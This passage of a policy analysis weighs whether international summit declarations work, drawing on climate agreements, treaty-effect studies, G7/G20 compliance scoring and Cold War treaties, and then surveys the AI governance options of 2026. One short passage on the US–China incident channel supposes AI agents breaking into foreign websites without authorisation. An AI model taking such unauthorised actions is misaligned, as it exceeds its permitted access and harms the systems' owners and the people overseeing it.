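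The withdrawal also made the remaining countries' policies look closer to their pledges. This gap narrowed mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge, which American policies were nowhere near meeting. Canada's departure from Kyoto similarly raised the compliance rate among the remaining countries, because Canada had been breaking its commitment.

### Diplomacy or cheaper solar panels

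UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering the projections and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Average growth in world emissions slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016 (Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026)). UNEP also reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions (Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026)). But governments might have adopted those policies without the treaty, so the cuts can't automatically be credited to it.

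The rival explanation for the fall in projected warming is technology. Since the Paris Agreement, the world's solar capacity has grown seven times faster than forecasters expected. Grist gives most of the credit to Chinese industry, which makes about 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and 60 per cent of its wind turbines, and describes China's motive as primarily economic. If forecasters in 2015 underestimated solar power, then part of the fall since then reflects the correction of their mistake, and the world may never have been heading for 4°C, even without an agreement.

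Semafor's *Trump’s long-term impact on global warming limited, reports suggest* (2025) notes that the research firm Rhodium Group projected the same warming under President Trump as it had under President Biden, because cheaper renewables and other countries' policies offset his changes. UNEP's lead author, Anne Olhoff, estimates that the American policy change will add about a tenth of a degree of warming by 2100 (Common Dreams' *Killing Progress on Climate Pollution Is 'Trump's Real Legacy'* (2026)). These findings suggest that renewables would continue to spread without American diplomacy, but they do not show that renewables would have become cheap without any diplomacy. German subsidies created much of the early market for solar panels, and Germany was trying to meet a Kyoto target at the time.

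So the agreements probably contributed to the fall in projected warming, directly through national policies and indirectly by lowering the price of solar panels. Estimating their share would require knowing what solar power would have cost without them, and any such figure would be close to a guess.

### The United States leaves again

President Trump first announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement in June 2017. The treaty's waiting periods delayed the exit until November 2020, and President Biden rejoined within months. The second exit was quicker, taking effect a year after the United States gave notice on 27 January 2025 (United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the official notice of withdrawal). The United States has also given notice that it will leave the 1992 convention itself on 27 February 2027 (United Nations' *United States of America* (2026)).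 Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote.

The treaty form therefore made leaving slower and more formal than ignoring a declaration would be. But it did little to limit emissions in the meantime, because the US target had never been binding and the government could drop its climate policies immediately. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, the largest increase of any country.

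André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian president of the 2025 COP, said in November 2026 that no country besides the United States had left the Paris Agreement or asked to leave the convention (Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026)). He presented this as proof of stronger cooperation. One would also expect it of an agreement under which each country chooses what to offer. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reported that Democratic politicians at that month's conference in Antalya, Turkey, promised that the United States would return.

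COP31 ended without an overall agreement, the first COP to do so since Copenhagen, according to Vasilopoulos in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the final text because it did not mention fossil fuels, while Russia and a group of Arab states would not accept one that did. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries signed up to a target of getting 35 per cent of their final energy from electricity by 2035 (Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026)). Much like the groups that made joint pledges at the nuclear summits, these countries did not need anyone else's consent.

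### What writers on AI summits conclude

Perlo wants AI summits to start serious discussions on binding, enforceable agreements, and thinks the slow progress of the COPs shows why they should. His best suggestion is to draft a text now, before the risks become concrete, so that governments have something ready if a crisis changes what they will accept. Climate negotiators also began before the science was settled. But his account of Kyoto is an argument against putting binding terms first. The exemption for China was unacceptable in Washington because the targets were binding, and he gives no reason to think the Senate would treat an AI treaty more favorably.

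Guiao, in *Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?*, worries about relying on the United States, which refused to sign the AI declaration two weeks after giving notice that it would leave the Paris Agreement. Some of his supporting facts are wrong. China emits far more than the United States, and growth in emissions has slowed since 2015, not accelerated. But his worry is sound, and it applies even more to AI. The US withdrawal took about a tenth of world emissions out of the climate agreement, while an AI agreement without the United States would leave out most of the companies that build frontier models.

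Few countries develop frontier AI, as Perlo recognises, so a declaration signed by only the United States and China could cover most frontier development, while one signed by 80 other governments would cover very little. Climate negotiators had to persuade a larger group, but they could lose any single country and still have a worthwhile agreement, which AI negotiators cannot.

### The five questions applied to Copenhagen, then and now

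| | As judged in December 2009 | As judged in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What was promised? | A 2°C aim, money, and national targets not yet written; nothing binding | The same, with targets for about 80 per cent of world emissions |
| Could anyone check it? | The money, yes; the targets were blank | Yes, since most pledges had a number and a date |
| What was done? | Nothing yet | A mixed record, with the money two years late |
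| What would have happened otherwise? | Many hoped for a binding treaty within a year or so | Probably more deadlock, then a similar system of pledges later |
| What else could they have had? | Critics wanted a wider Kyoto | A more open drafting process; a wider Kyoto had little chance |

The EU and China met their 2020 targets under the Copenhagen Accord. The United States met its target only because the pandemic cut its emissions that year, and Canada missed its target despite the pandemic. Rich countries first reached the accord's goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance in 2022, two years late, by the OECD's count. Compliance was worse than under the Kyoto Protocol, which had full compliance, but Copenhagen did better at getting the largest emitters to accept any target.

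Copenhagen's contribution to the later system is less certain. Australia had already proposed in 2009 that each country write its own schedule of commitments, and the Senate's position had ruled out most alternatives for the United States since 1997. Governments would probably have reached something like the Paris Agreement without Copenhagen, but the summit most likely sped this up, because the leaders of the United States and China had personally agreed to the approach and their officials then had pledges to work with.

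The critics of 2009 described the Copenhagen Accord's text correctly but judged its effect too soon. They could have learned more well before 2015. Countries' pledges were due in the annexes six weeks after the conference, and by the following December governments had written them into a formal decision. A fair critic could have set those two dates in advance and revised the verdict at each. Later verdicts can change too. In 2015 the accord looked like the groundwork for a great success. Now that UNEP projects 2.6°C of warming even if countries keep their pledges, it looks like the start of a system that has improved matters without coming close to its own goal of 2°C.

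The same early test applies only to AI summit texts that left signatories something to fill in later, as the companies' promise at Seoul did. The governments at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi included no blank annex and set no date for national pledges, so critics who called those texts empty at the time have had little reason to change their minds.

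## What studies of many treaties and summit promises find

Helsinki, the nuclear summits and the climate agreements are not a representative sample of international promises, because people study them for their memorable successes or failures. Governments have made thousands of other promises that hardly anyone remembers. Studies that cover many agreements reduce this bias, but they lose the detail that would explain why a particular promise worked.

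### Treaties whose effects researchers have measured

In the broadest study, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues gathered every quantitative evaluation they could find of a treaty between more than two countries. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that they searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations. They then pooled the 82 higher-quality studies, which gave them 199 estimates of a treaty's effect.

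The evaluations measured outcomes as different as child labour, migration and health. To compare them, the team converted each estimate into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. If one treaty seems to reduce child labour by 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, and another seems to raise trade by 15 per cent, with a standard error of 5, both have a Z-statistic of 3. Anything above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. But a Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect shows up in the data, so a tiny effect in a huge data set can have as high a Z-statistic as a large effect in a small one.

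In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what they were meant to. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. Two of the largest intended effects were on social questions, child labour and migration, and both came from a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results, including an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

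The result for the children's convention deserves some suspicion because nearly every country has joined, leaving researchers almost no outsiders to compare with the members. They mostly have to compare countries before and after joining, and many joined in the early 1990s, when the Soviet collapse and several economic crises were also affecting children.

The team also tested four design features in treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight bodies, transparency rules, and enforcement such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. But governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, or when a breach would be easy to prove, and such treaties would probably have done better even without penalties.

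"Mostly failed" is also a stronger claim than the data support. Asked the title question in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier answered "Not really." He is more careful in his own brief, where he allows that many of these treaties may have been "insufficiently studied". The evidence covers 53 treaties out of more than 250,000, and a study that detects no effect may have been too small to detect one.

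### What the treaty evidence implies for declarations

The pool contains treaties but no declarations, so it cannot show whether a declaration does better or worse than a treaty on the same subject. It does weaken the common criticism that governments at summits should have signed a treaty instead, which usually assumes that the treaty would have worked. On this evidence, critics should allow for both the chance that governments refuse to sign a treaty and the chance that it changes little if they do.

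The finding on enforcement counts against summit declarations, which have none. The finding on transparency and oversight also weakens the case for adding progress reports and review meetings to AI summits, although these seem to have helped at Helsinki and in the nuclear summit series. An average across many treaties includes many reports that nobody reads, whereas at Helsinki dissidents supplied evidence that Western governments wanted to use. A review at an AI summit could still do some good, but the pooled results are a reason to expect little from one that no outsider uses.

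The timing of the effects is more favourable to defenders of declarations. Studies that measured effects at signing found larger ones than studies that measured them at ratification, and Democracy Without Borders reports no effects when treaties came into force. A country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has very little legal duty under it, so it is in roughly the same position as a country that has endorsed a declaration. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour by spreading shared norms.

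The finding has at least two other explanations. A government that signs a treaty expects to be bound later and may start adapting early, which it has no reason to do after a declaration. Or it may sign because it has already begun to change its policy, in which case the signature did not cause the change. The finding is compatible with declarations having an effect, but it is not evidence that they do.

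Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also tended to do better. Poirier and Hoffman think large groups weaken a text to reach consensus, as happened at New Delhi. They call the pattern only suggestive, and small groups may also choose easier subjects.

In 2010 the World Health Organization's members adopted a voluntary code that discourages rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses from countries with severe shortages. A direct evaluation, *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*, found that after four years most informants in four high-income countries reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code. Informants had said much the same after eleven months. These findings rest on informants' opinions about what the code caused, and their countries had something to lose by complying. But the informants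 were the people best placed to notice an effect, and the code had been in place longer than the Bletchley Declaration has been now.

### How researchers in Toronto score summit promises

Two research groups at the University of Toronto have been scoring leaders' promises for years, one for the G7 and the other for the G20. After each summit, they list the commitments in the leaders' texts, choose some to assess, and search public sources for what each member did. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what it promised. The groups average these scores and convert the average, S, into a percentage using P = 50 × (S + 1).

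G7 members scored 90 per cent for compliance with their summit promises from both 2021 and 2022, 96 per cent for 2023, 92 per cent for 2024 and 80 per cent for 2025 (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*). *G7 France*, a volume on the 2026 Évian summit, puts the G7's long-run average at 78 per cent. The G20, which is larger and more divided, does worse. It scored 70 per cent for its 2024 summit (Wu and Kaur 2025, *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*), and the G20 Research Group puts its average over all summits at 71 per cent.

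The G20's 70 per cent compliance score is an average that counts partial compliance as half, so it is not the share of promises kept. If every government partly complied with every promise, the score would be 50 per cent. A score of 70 per cent could mean that governments fully complied in 40 per cent of cases and partly complied in the other 60 per cent.

The averages also leave out most promises. The Toronto researchers scored 20 of the 148 commitments from the 2025 G7 summit and 13 of the 174 from the G20 summit in Rio. For the G20, they look for commitments that they can measure and that members can at least partly carry out within a year. These criteria suit an annual report, but they exclude slow and difficult promises, which one would expect to fail more often.

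Some of the G7's 2025 promises show how little the score depends on difficulty.

| What G7 leaders promised in 2025 | What keeping it required | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "We are determined to enhance border management and enforcement" | Policies most members already wanted | 100% |
| "Sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for smaller firms | Continuing existing spending | 88% |
| "Reiterate our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East" | Diplomacy of almost any kind | 81% |
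| "Develop a roadmap" for critical minerals markets, with minimum criteria | Producing a new document together | 31% |

A government can keep a promise to "sustain" its investments without changing anything. By contrast, anyone could see whether the roadmap existed and what criteria it set, and it had the lowest score of the 20. Four examples cannot establish a rule, but they are consistent with the suspicion that governments do best on promises that require the least from them.

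### Argentina's perfect score on fiscal policy

At Rio in November 2024, the G20 leaders promised that their fiscal policies would safeguard sustainability, "rebuild buffers", stay friendly to growth and encourage investment. Wu and Kaur split the promise into five parts. A government got full marks for strong action on at least four parts, and half marks for either strong action on two or three or moderate action on four or five. Moderate action included attending meetings and affirming the goal in words. The average score was 83 per cent.

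Argentina received full marks. The evidence includes a decree dissolving several public trust funds, which President Javier Milei signed on 25 November, six days after the summit closed, as well as agreements to settle debts with the provinces and a new loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Milei had won the presidency a year earlier by promising to cut the state drastically, and he had been cutting spending since he took office. The G20 declaration is very unlikely to have prompted any of these actions. On women's employment and greenhouse gases, where the G20 text went against his programme, Argentina received the lowest possible score.

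The compliance is real, and Wu and Kaur do not claim that the summit caused it. The summit probably had almost no effect in this case, because nearly all of the compliance would have happened without it. The same was true of the invented Pledge A, which nearly everyone kept but which changed only one government's conduct.

President Biden endorsed the Rio declaration two months before leaving office, and the United States then scored 27 per cent for compliance, the lowest of any G20 member. His successor opposed much of what he had endorsed and faced no penalty for dropping it.

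### The Gleneagles aid pledge

At Gleneagles, Scotland, in July 2005, the G8 (the G7 plus Russia) made a promise that was unusually easy to check. The leaders expected rich countries to raise annual aid by about $50 billion between 2004 and 2010, with half of the increase going to Africa. By the OECD's count, annual aid rose by about $30 billion after adjusting for inflation, roughly $20 billion short. Africa received about $11 billion of its promised $25 billion increase. The OECD found that slower economic growth explained only about $1 billion of the shortfall, and that most of the rest came from donors not keeping their promises.

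A score taken after one year would have missed the shortfall, which became clear only as the deadline approached. Aid jumped in 2005, largely because donors counted the debts they cancelled for Iraq and Nigeria as aid.

Governments missed the Gleneagles aid target, but it may have had more effect than many promises that governments kept. Aid rose by more than a third in real terms, and campaigners could cite a figure and a date when governments fell behind. The summit's share of that increase is uncertain. Some of the money was coming anyway, because EU members had set themselves aid targets two months earlier and the American increase had also begun before the summit. If the summit added even $5 billion a year for poor countries, that would be worth more than perfect compliance with the Rio sentence on fiscal policy.

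### Why most governments comply

Political scientists have disagreed since the 1990s about what high compliance means. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states tend to keep their agreements. They reasoned that governments negotiate texts that suit their interests, officials find it easier to follow an agreed rule than to keep reconsidering it, and most leaders accept that they ought to keep their word. They attributed most violations to unclear wording, a lack of money or skill to comply, or changes that take longer than expected.

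On this view, penalties are the wrong response to most breaches. Governments rarely impose them because doing so is expensive, and penalties do not help a government that cannot afford to comply. Chayes and Chayes preferred reporting, help with settling disputes, and technical and financial support.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was high but thought this was mainly because most agreements were shallow, requiring little more than governments would have done anyway. Such agreements can succeed without penalties, but that doesn't show whether more demanding ones could.

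Their argument is that the temptation to cheat grows as an agreement demands more. A government will keep its promise if it would gain less by cheating than it would lose from the deal's collapse and any penalty combined. In an invented example, two countries agree to trim their tariffs. Each could gain 1 by cheating but would lose 3 if the deal collapsed, so both comply without any penalty. If they agree to abolish tariffs, each might gain 10 by cheating and lose 8 from the collapse, so the deal holds only if cheating also carries a penalty of more than 2. Deeper agreements therefore need stronger enforcement unless the value of continued cooperation grows as fast as the temptation to cheat, as it will in some agreements.

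Both sides of this dispute predict the Toronto averages, so evidence about depth is needed to decide between the two positions. That evidence leans towards Downs and his co-authors on promises that put a country or company at a disadvantage against its rivals. Trade agreements, which are deep and carry penalties, did best in Hoffman and colleagues' pool. The AI companies at Seoul mostly kept their promise to publish a safety framework, which required little of them, but several abandoned or weakened their promise to stop when competition made it hard to keep.

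Some good cases also support Chayes and Chayes. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss its Montreal Protocol deadline for ending production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Other members responded mainly by paying to close the factories, and production ended around 2000. Russia also faced a penalty in the form of limits on exporting the chemicals, but a fine would hardly have helped a bankrupt industry convert. American help similarly made it easier for Ukraine to keep its promise on uranium.

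The two accounts partly describe different problems. Help works when a government wants to comply but cannot, and penalties are more useful when it can comply but would gain by breaking its promise. A promise to slow AI development would therefore probably need penalties.

### Why governments choose non-binding texts

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that governments often choose weaker forms of agreement for good reasons. Downs and his co-authors could leave a different impression, that a text without penalties is just a failed attempt at a better one. Abbott and Snidal described agreements by how binding the obligation is, how precise the wording is, and how much authority the parties delegate to a court or another body to interpret and apply the agreement. "Hard" law is strong on all three, and "soft" law is weaker on at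 least one.

Soft law is usually quicker to negotiate, because a government that can leave easily has less reason to fight over every clause. It also takes less control away from national authorities. Above all, it suits subjects that governments do not yet understand. A state that cannot tell who will gain from a rule in ten years may refuse to be bound by it but agree to try it and revise it.

All three reasons apply to AI, where capabilities can change between one summit and the next. Washington's insistence on a non-binding Final Act at Helsinki also fits Abbott and Snidal's account of why a sincere government might prefer a declaration. But governments that never meant to act would choose the same form, so an outsider has to look at a government's conduct to find out whether it was sincere.

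### Who signs in the first place

Governments that join an agreement differ from those that stay out, and this difference can be mistaken for an effect of the agreement. Hathaway (2007), in *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, argues that a state's willingness to join depends on how it expects the treaty to affect it, largely through its own courts and politics. A democracy with a poor human rights record therefore has reason to hesitate, because its citizens might use the treaty against it, while a dictatorship with a poor record can sign freely because nobody at home can enforce the treaty.

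If she is right, the members of a human rights treaty will include many democracies that already complied and many dictatorships that never intended to. An average over both groups would show little effect even if the treaty mattered a good deal in the few countries between them. This may partly explain why the pooled human rights results are so poor.

The clearest demonstration comes from two studies of the same promise that reached different conclusions. Under Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement, a country agrees not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as buying imports. Members could delay accepting this duty indefinitely, and many waited decades. Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that countries that had accepted it were less likely to restrict payments, even after she accounted for differences in their economies. She concluded that the legal commitment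 changed behaviour, mainly because governments worried about their reputations with investors.

Jana von Stein reexamined the commitment in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). The IMF encouraged countries to accept Article VIII once they were ready to do without restrictions, so those that accepted had often already done the hard part. Some of what made them ready, such as a finance minister's determination, does not appear in economic statistics. Von Stein used a statistical model that estimates how such hidden factors affect both whether a country signs and how it behaves afterward. Once she allowed for them, little of the effect remained, so in her terms the treaty screened countries more than it constrained them.

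Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same journal. They paired countries that had accepted the duty with countries that had looked similar beforehand but had not accepted it, and still found an effect. Neither method is clearly better. Matching cannot account for unrecorded differences between countries, and von Stein's model depends on assumptions about them.

Experts could not agree whether a precise promise had worked, even with decades of data on it. The AI declarations make vaguer promises, there are only a few years of evidence on them, and their signatories chose to take part, so nobody could know enough to make a confident claim about their average effect, in either direction.

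### Binding treaties that nobody could enforce

Two of the most ambitious treaties of the twentieth century had full legal force and almost no means of making anyone comply.

In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of August 1928, fifteen states, including Germany, Italy and Japan, renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Dozens more joined. The pact had no penalties, court or monitoring body. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and the pact became a standard example of naive diplomacy.

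Oona Hathaway, who also wrote the article on human rights treaties, and her Yale colleague Scott Shapiro defend the pact in *The Internationalists* (2017). They argue that before 1928 a state could lawfully go to war to settle a grievance and keep the land it took, and that the pact removed this right and other international law slowly changed to match. The United States refused to recognise Japan's gains in Manchuria, the Allies prosecuted German leaders for waging aggressive war, and most of the territory seized in those years was later returned. By their count, states conquered territory about once every ten months in the century before the pact and about once every four years after 1948.

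It is hard to tell how much the pact contributed to the striking decline in conquest. The comparison skips the twenty years after the signing, which included some of the largest conquests in history. By 1948 the world also had the UN Charter, American military dominance and nuclear weapons, any of which could have deterred conquest. Hathaway and Shapiro make a good case that the pact changed what lawyers and diplomats considered legitimate, but a weaker one that this change, rather than the new balance of power, kept borders in place. If they are even partly right, though, a promise without enforcement had an important effect after failing completely for over a decade.

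The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped draft the convention, ratified it and then expanded its weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

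The United States complied, but President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. The Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale, so the treaty's early record does not show that it changed the behavior of either of the two largest military powers. It may have had more influence elsewhere, since no government now openly claims a right to such weapons. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine plant. A stricter legal duty would not have solved the problem of verification, because the Soviet Union was already violating a clear ban and relied on nobody being able to look inside its buildings.

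## The alternatives open to governments on AI

Governments kept working on other AI agreements and laws after the summits began. Critics who call the summits a waste of effort presumably think the effort should have gone into one of these alternatives, so the alternatives' results matter too. By late 2026, the only rules with real penalties for frontier developers came from individual jurisdictions, and a binding treaty on AI had not come into force.

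### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's 46 member states spent two years negotiating its Framework Convention on AI with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. They adopted it on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. Its parties accept a legal duty to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

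The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of which must be members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. As of late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 20 countries and the EU as signatories, but only the EU as having ratified it. The EU took on few new obligations when it ratified the convention in May 2026, because it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which was already law.

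The convention has wide exemptions. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet in use. This last exemption matters most for frontier AI, because several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that companies were still training or testing. For private companies, each government may either apply the convention's duties directly, as Norway has said it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine chose to do.

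The treaty would do little about dangerous models even if it came into force tomorrow. People who wanted a treaty instead of the Bletchley Declaration should take this example seriously, because mostly sympathetic governments wrote it and it was still narrow and slow.

The summits made almost no difference to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which was already being negotiated before Bletchley. But Canada and Japan signed it on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, so that summit may have given them a convenient occasion.

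### Laws with fines attached

The EU's AI Act is the strongest law on frontier models. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, two and a half years before Bletchley, and gained its full powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The heaviest duties, which include testing for severe risks and reporting serious incidents, apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The law covers every company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

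The British institute lacks the powers that European regulators have. A company could avoid those powers by keeping a model out of Europe, but it would lose a very large market.

American states have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI.

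For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of revenue. A fine that small would not deter such a company by itself. A finding that it had broken its own published policy might, because it would embarrass the company and help anyone suing it.

California's law reaches further than the EU's in one respect. The AI Act applies to models that a company places on the European market, so it may not cover a model that the developer uses only internally. California requires the largest developers to send the state government summaries of the risks they see in such use.

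These laws have weak points. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by 16 months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*), but it left the powers over general-purpose models in place. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His June 2026 executive order offers developers a voluntary arrangement to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

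As written, these laws do more than any summit text, though it is too early to say whether the Commission will use its new powers firmly. They took between about one and five years to come into force. The summits probably shaped the laws a little, since the Seoul pledge spread the safety frameworks that lawmakers then wrote into them.

### The UN's dialogue and panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact. The panel assesses evidence, and the Dialogue is a meeting of governments, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The EU's delegate called the Dialogue the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members in his statement (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

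Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind anyone. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise its evidence. The panel has three years, and the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarise a Brookings Institution meeting at which experts discussed the Geneva session. The experts were mildly positive, but some found the session abstract and could not see where it would lead.

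The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Perhaps the most useful finding from the process is that governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The shift of the AI summits from safety to "impact" therefore reflects a real preference among governments, not just the choices of the French and Indian hosts. The same preference would influence a negotiation among all 193 UN members.

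In New Delhi, the United States had attacked the Dialogue, but it still sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The Paris summit statement added little to the UN process. The scientific report begun at Bletchley probably helped it more, because Bengio has a leading role in both the report and the UN panel, and the two describe many of the same risks.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

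Tanner and colleagues report the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. An agreement between the two countries would cover most frontier development.

Presidents Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). American officials did announce a continuing dialogue and a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said the dialogue would also let the two sides share methods for testing advanced models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

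For a US-China incident channel to work, a company that notices its system has done something dangerous would have to tell its own government, and officials there would have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to alert the other government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report, and then an agreed threshold. California's law already requires such reports, but they go to the state rather than the federal government.

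Analysts differ on which AI incidents would trigger a warning between the United States and China. Triolo expects that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country would trigger one. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If American agents broke into a Chinese website for developers and damaged nothing, that would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

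The best-documented exchange since September is the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi spoke more generally about keeping AI under human control. It is unclear whether officials have also held a separate session of the dialogue.

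The new understanding has some precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in the AI talks the two governments held in Geneva that May. It is broader than the nuclear agreement but even less formal. The two countries also continued to compete. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

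A working channel could still be worth more than a declaration with 80 signatures, because it would connect the two governments most able to act on a warning. It is only a plan at the moment, and there is little sign that the AI summits helped or hindered it, since it came out of bilateral meetings mostly about trade and security.

### The September call and its sequel in Paris

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It carries 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so reports of 22 states seem to have counted names rather than countries. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries in *Dutch government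 publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

The leaders want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

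Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and names no thresholds. The leaders also demand "mandatory" testing from companies, but only a legislature can make testing mandatory, and none of the signatories promised in the text to pass such a law at home.

By the end of October, leaders from 31 countries had joined an online meeting about the call, and experts were to examine possible international mechanisms next, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. On 9 November, President Macron brought together about 50 participants, some by video, to discuss AI security. They included the US Treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

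The meeting produced the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. They promised to build a common framework for evaluating models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Developers also agreed to provide ways to interrupt a model, and governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

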